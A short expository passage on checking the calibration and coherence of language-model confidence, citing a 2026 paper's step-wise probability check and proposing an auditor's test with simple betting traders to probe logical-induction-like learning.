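For multi-step problems, *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a different check, comparing a model's confidence in its whole answer with its confidence in the steps. If the model gives its first step a 90 per cent chance of being correct and its second an 80 per cent chance given that the first is correct, it should give a 72 per cent chance that both are correct.

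After scoring coherence, the auditor can compute the digits and check how often claims priced at 10 cents were true. To test for anything like logical induction, the auditor would also have to let the agent learn by giving it a record of the settled digits to read before it prices the next one. The auditor could then have a few simple traders bet against the agent, such as one that buys whenever a claim about a digit is priced below 8 cents, and check whether their gains level off. None of the studies above does this. If a simple trader kept gaining steadily, the agent would have missed a pattern.
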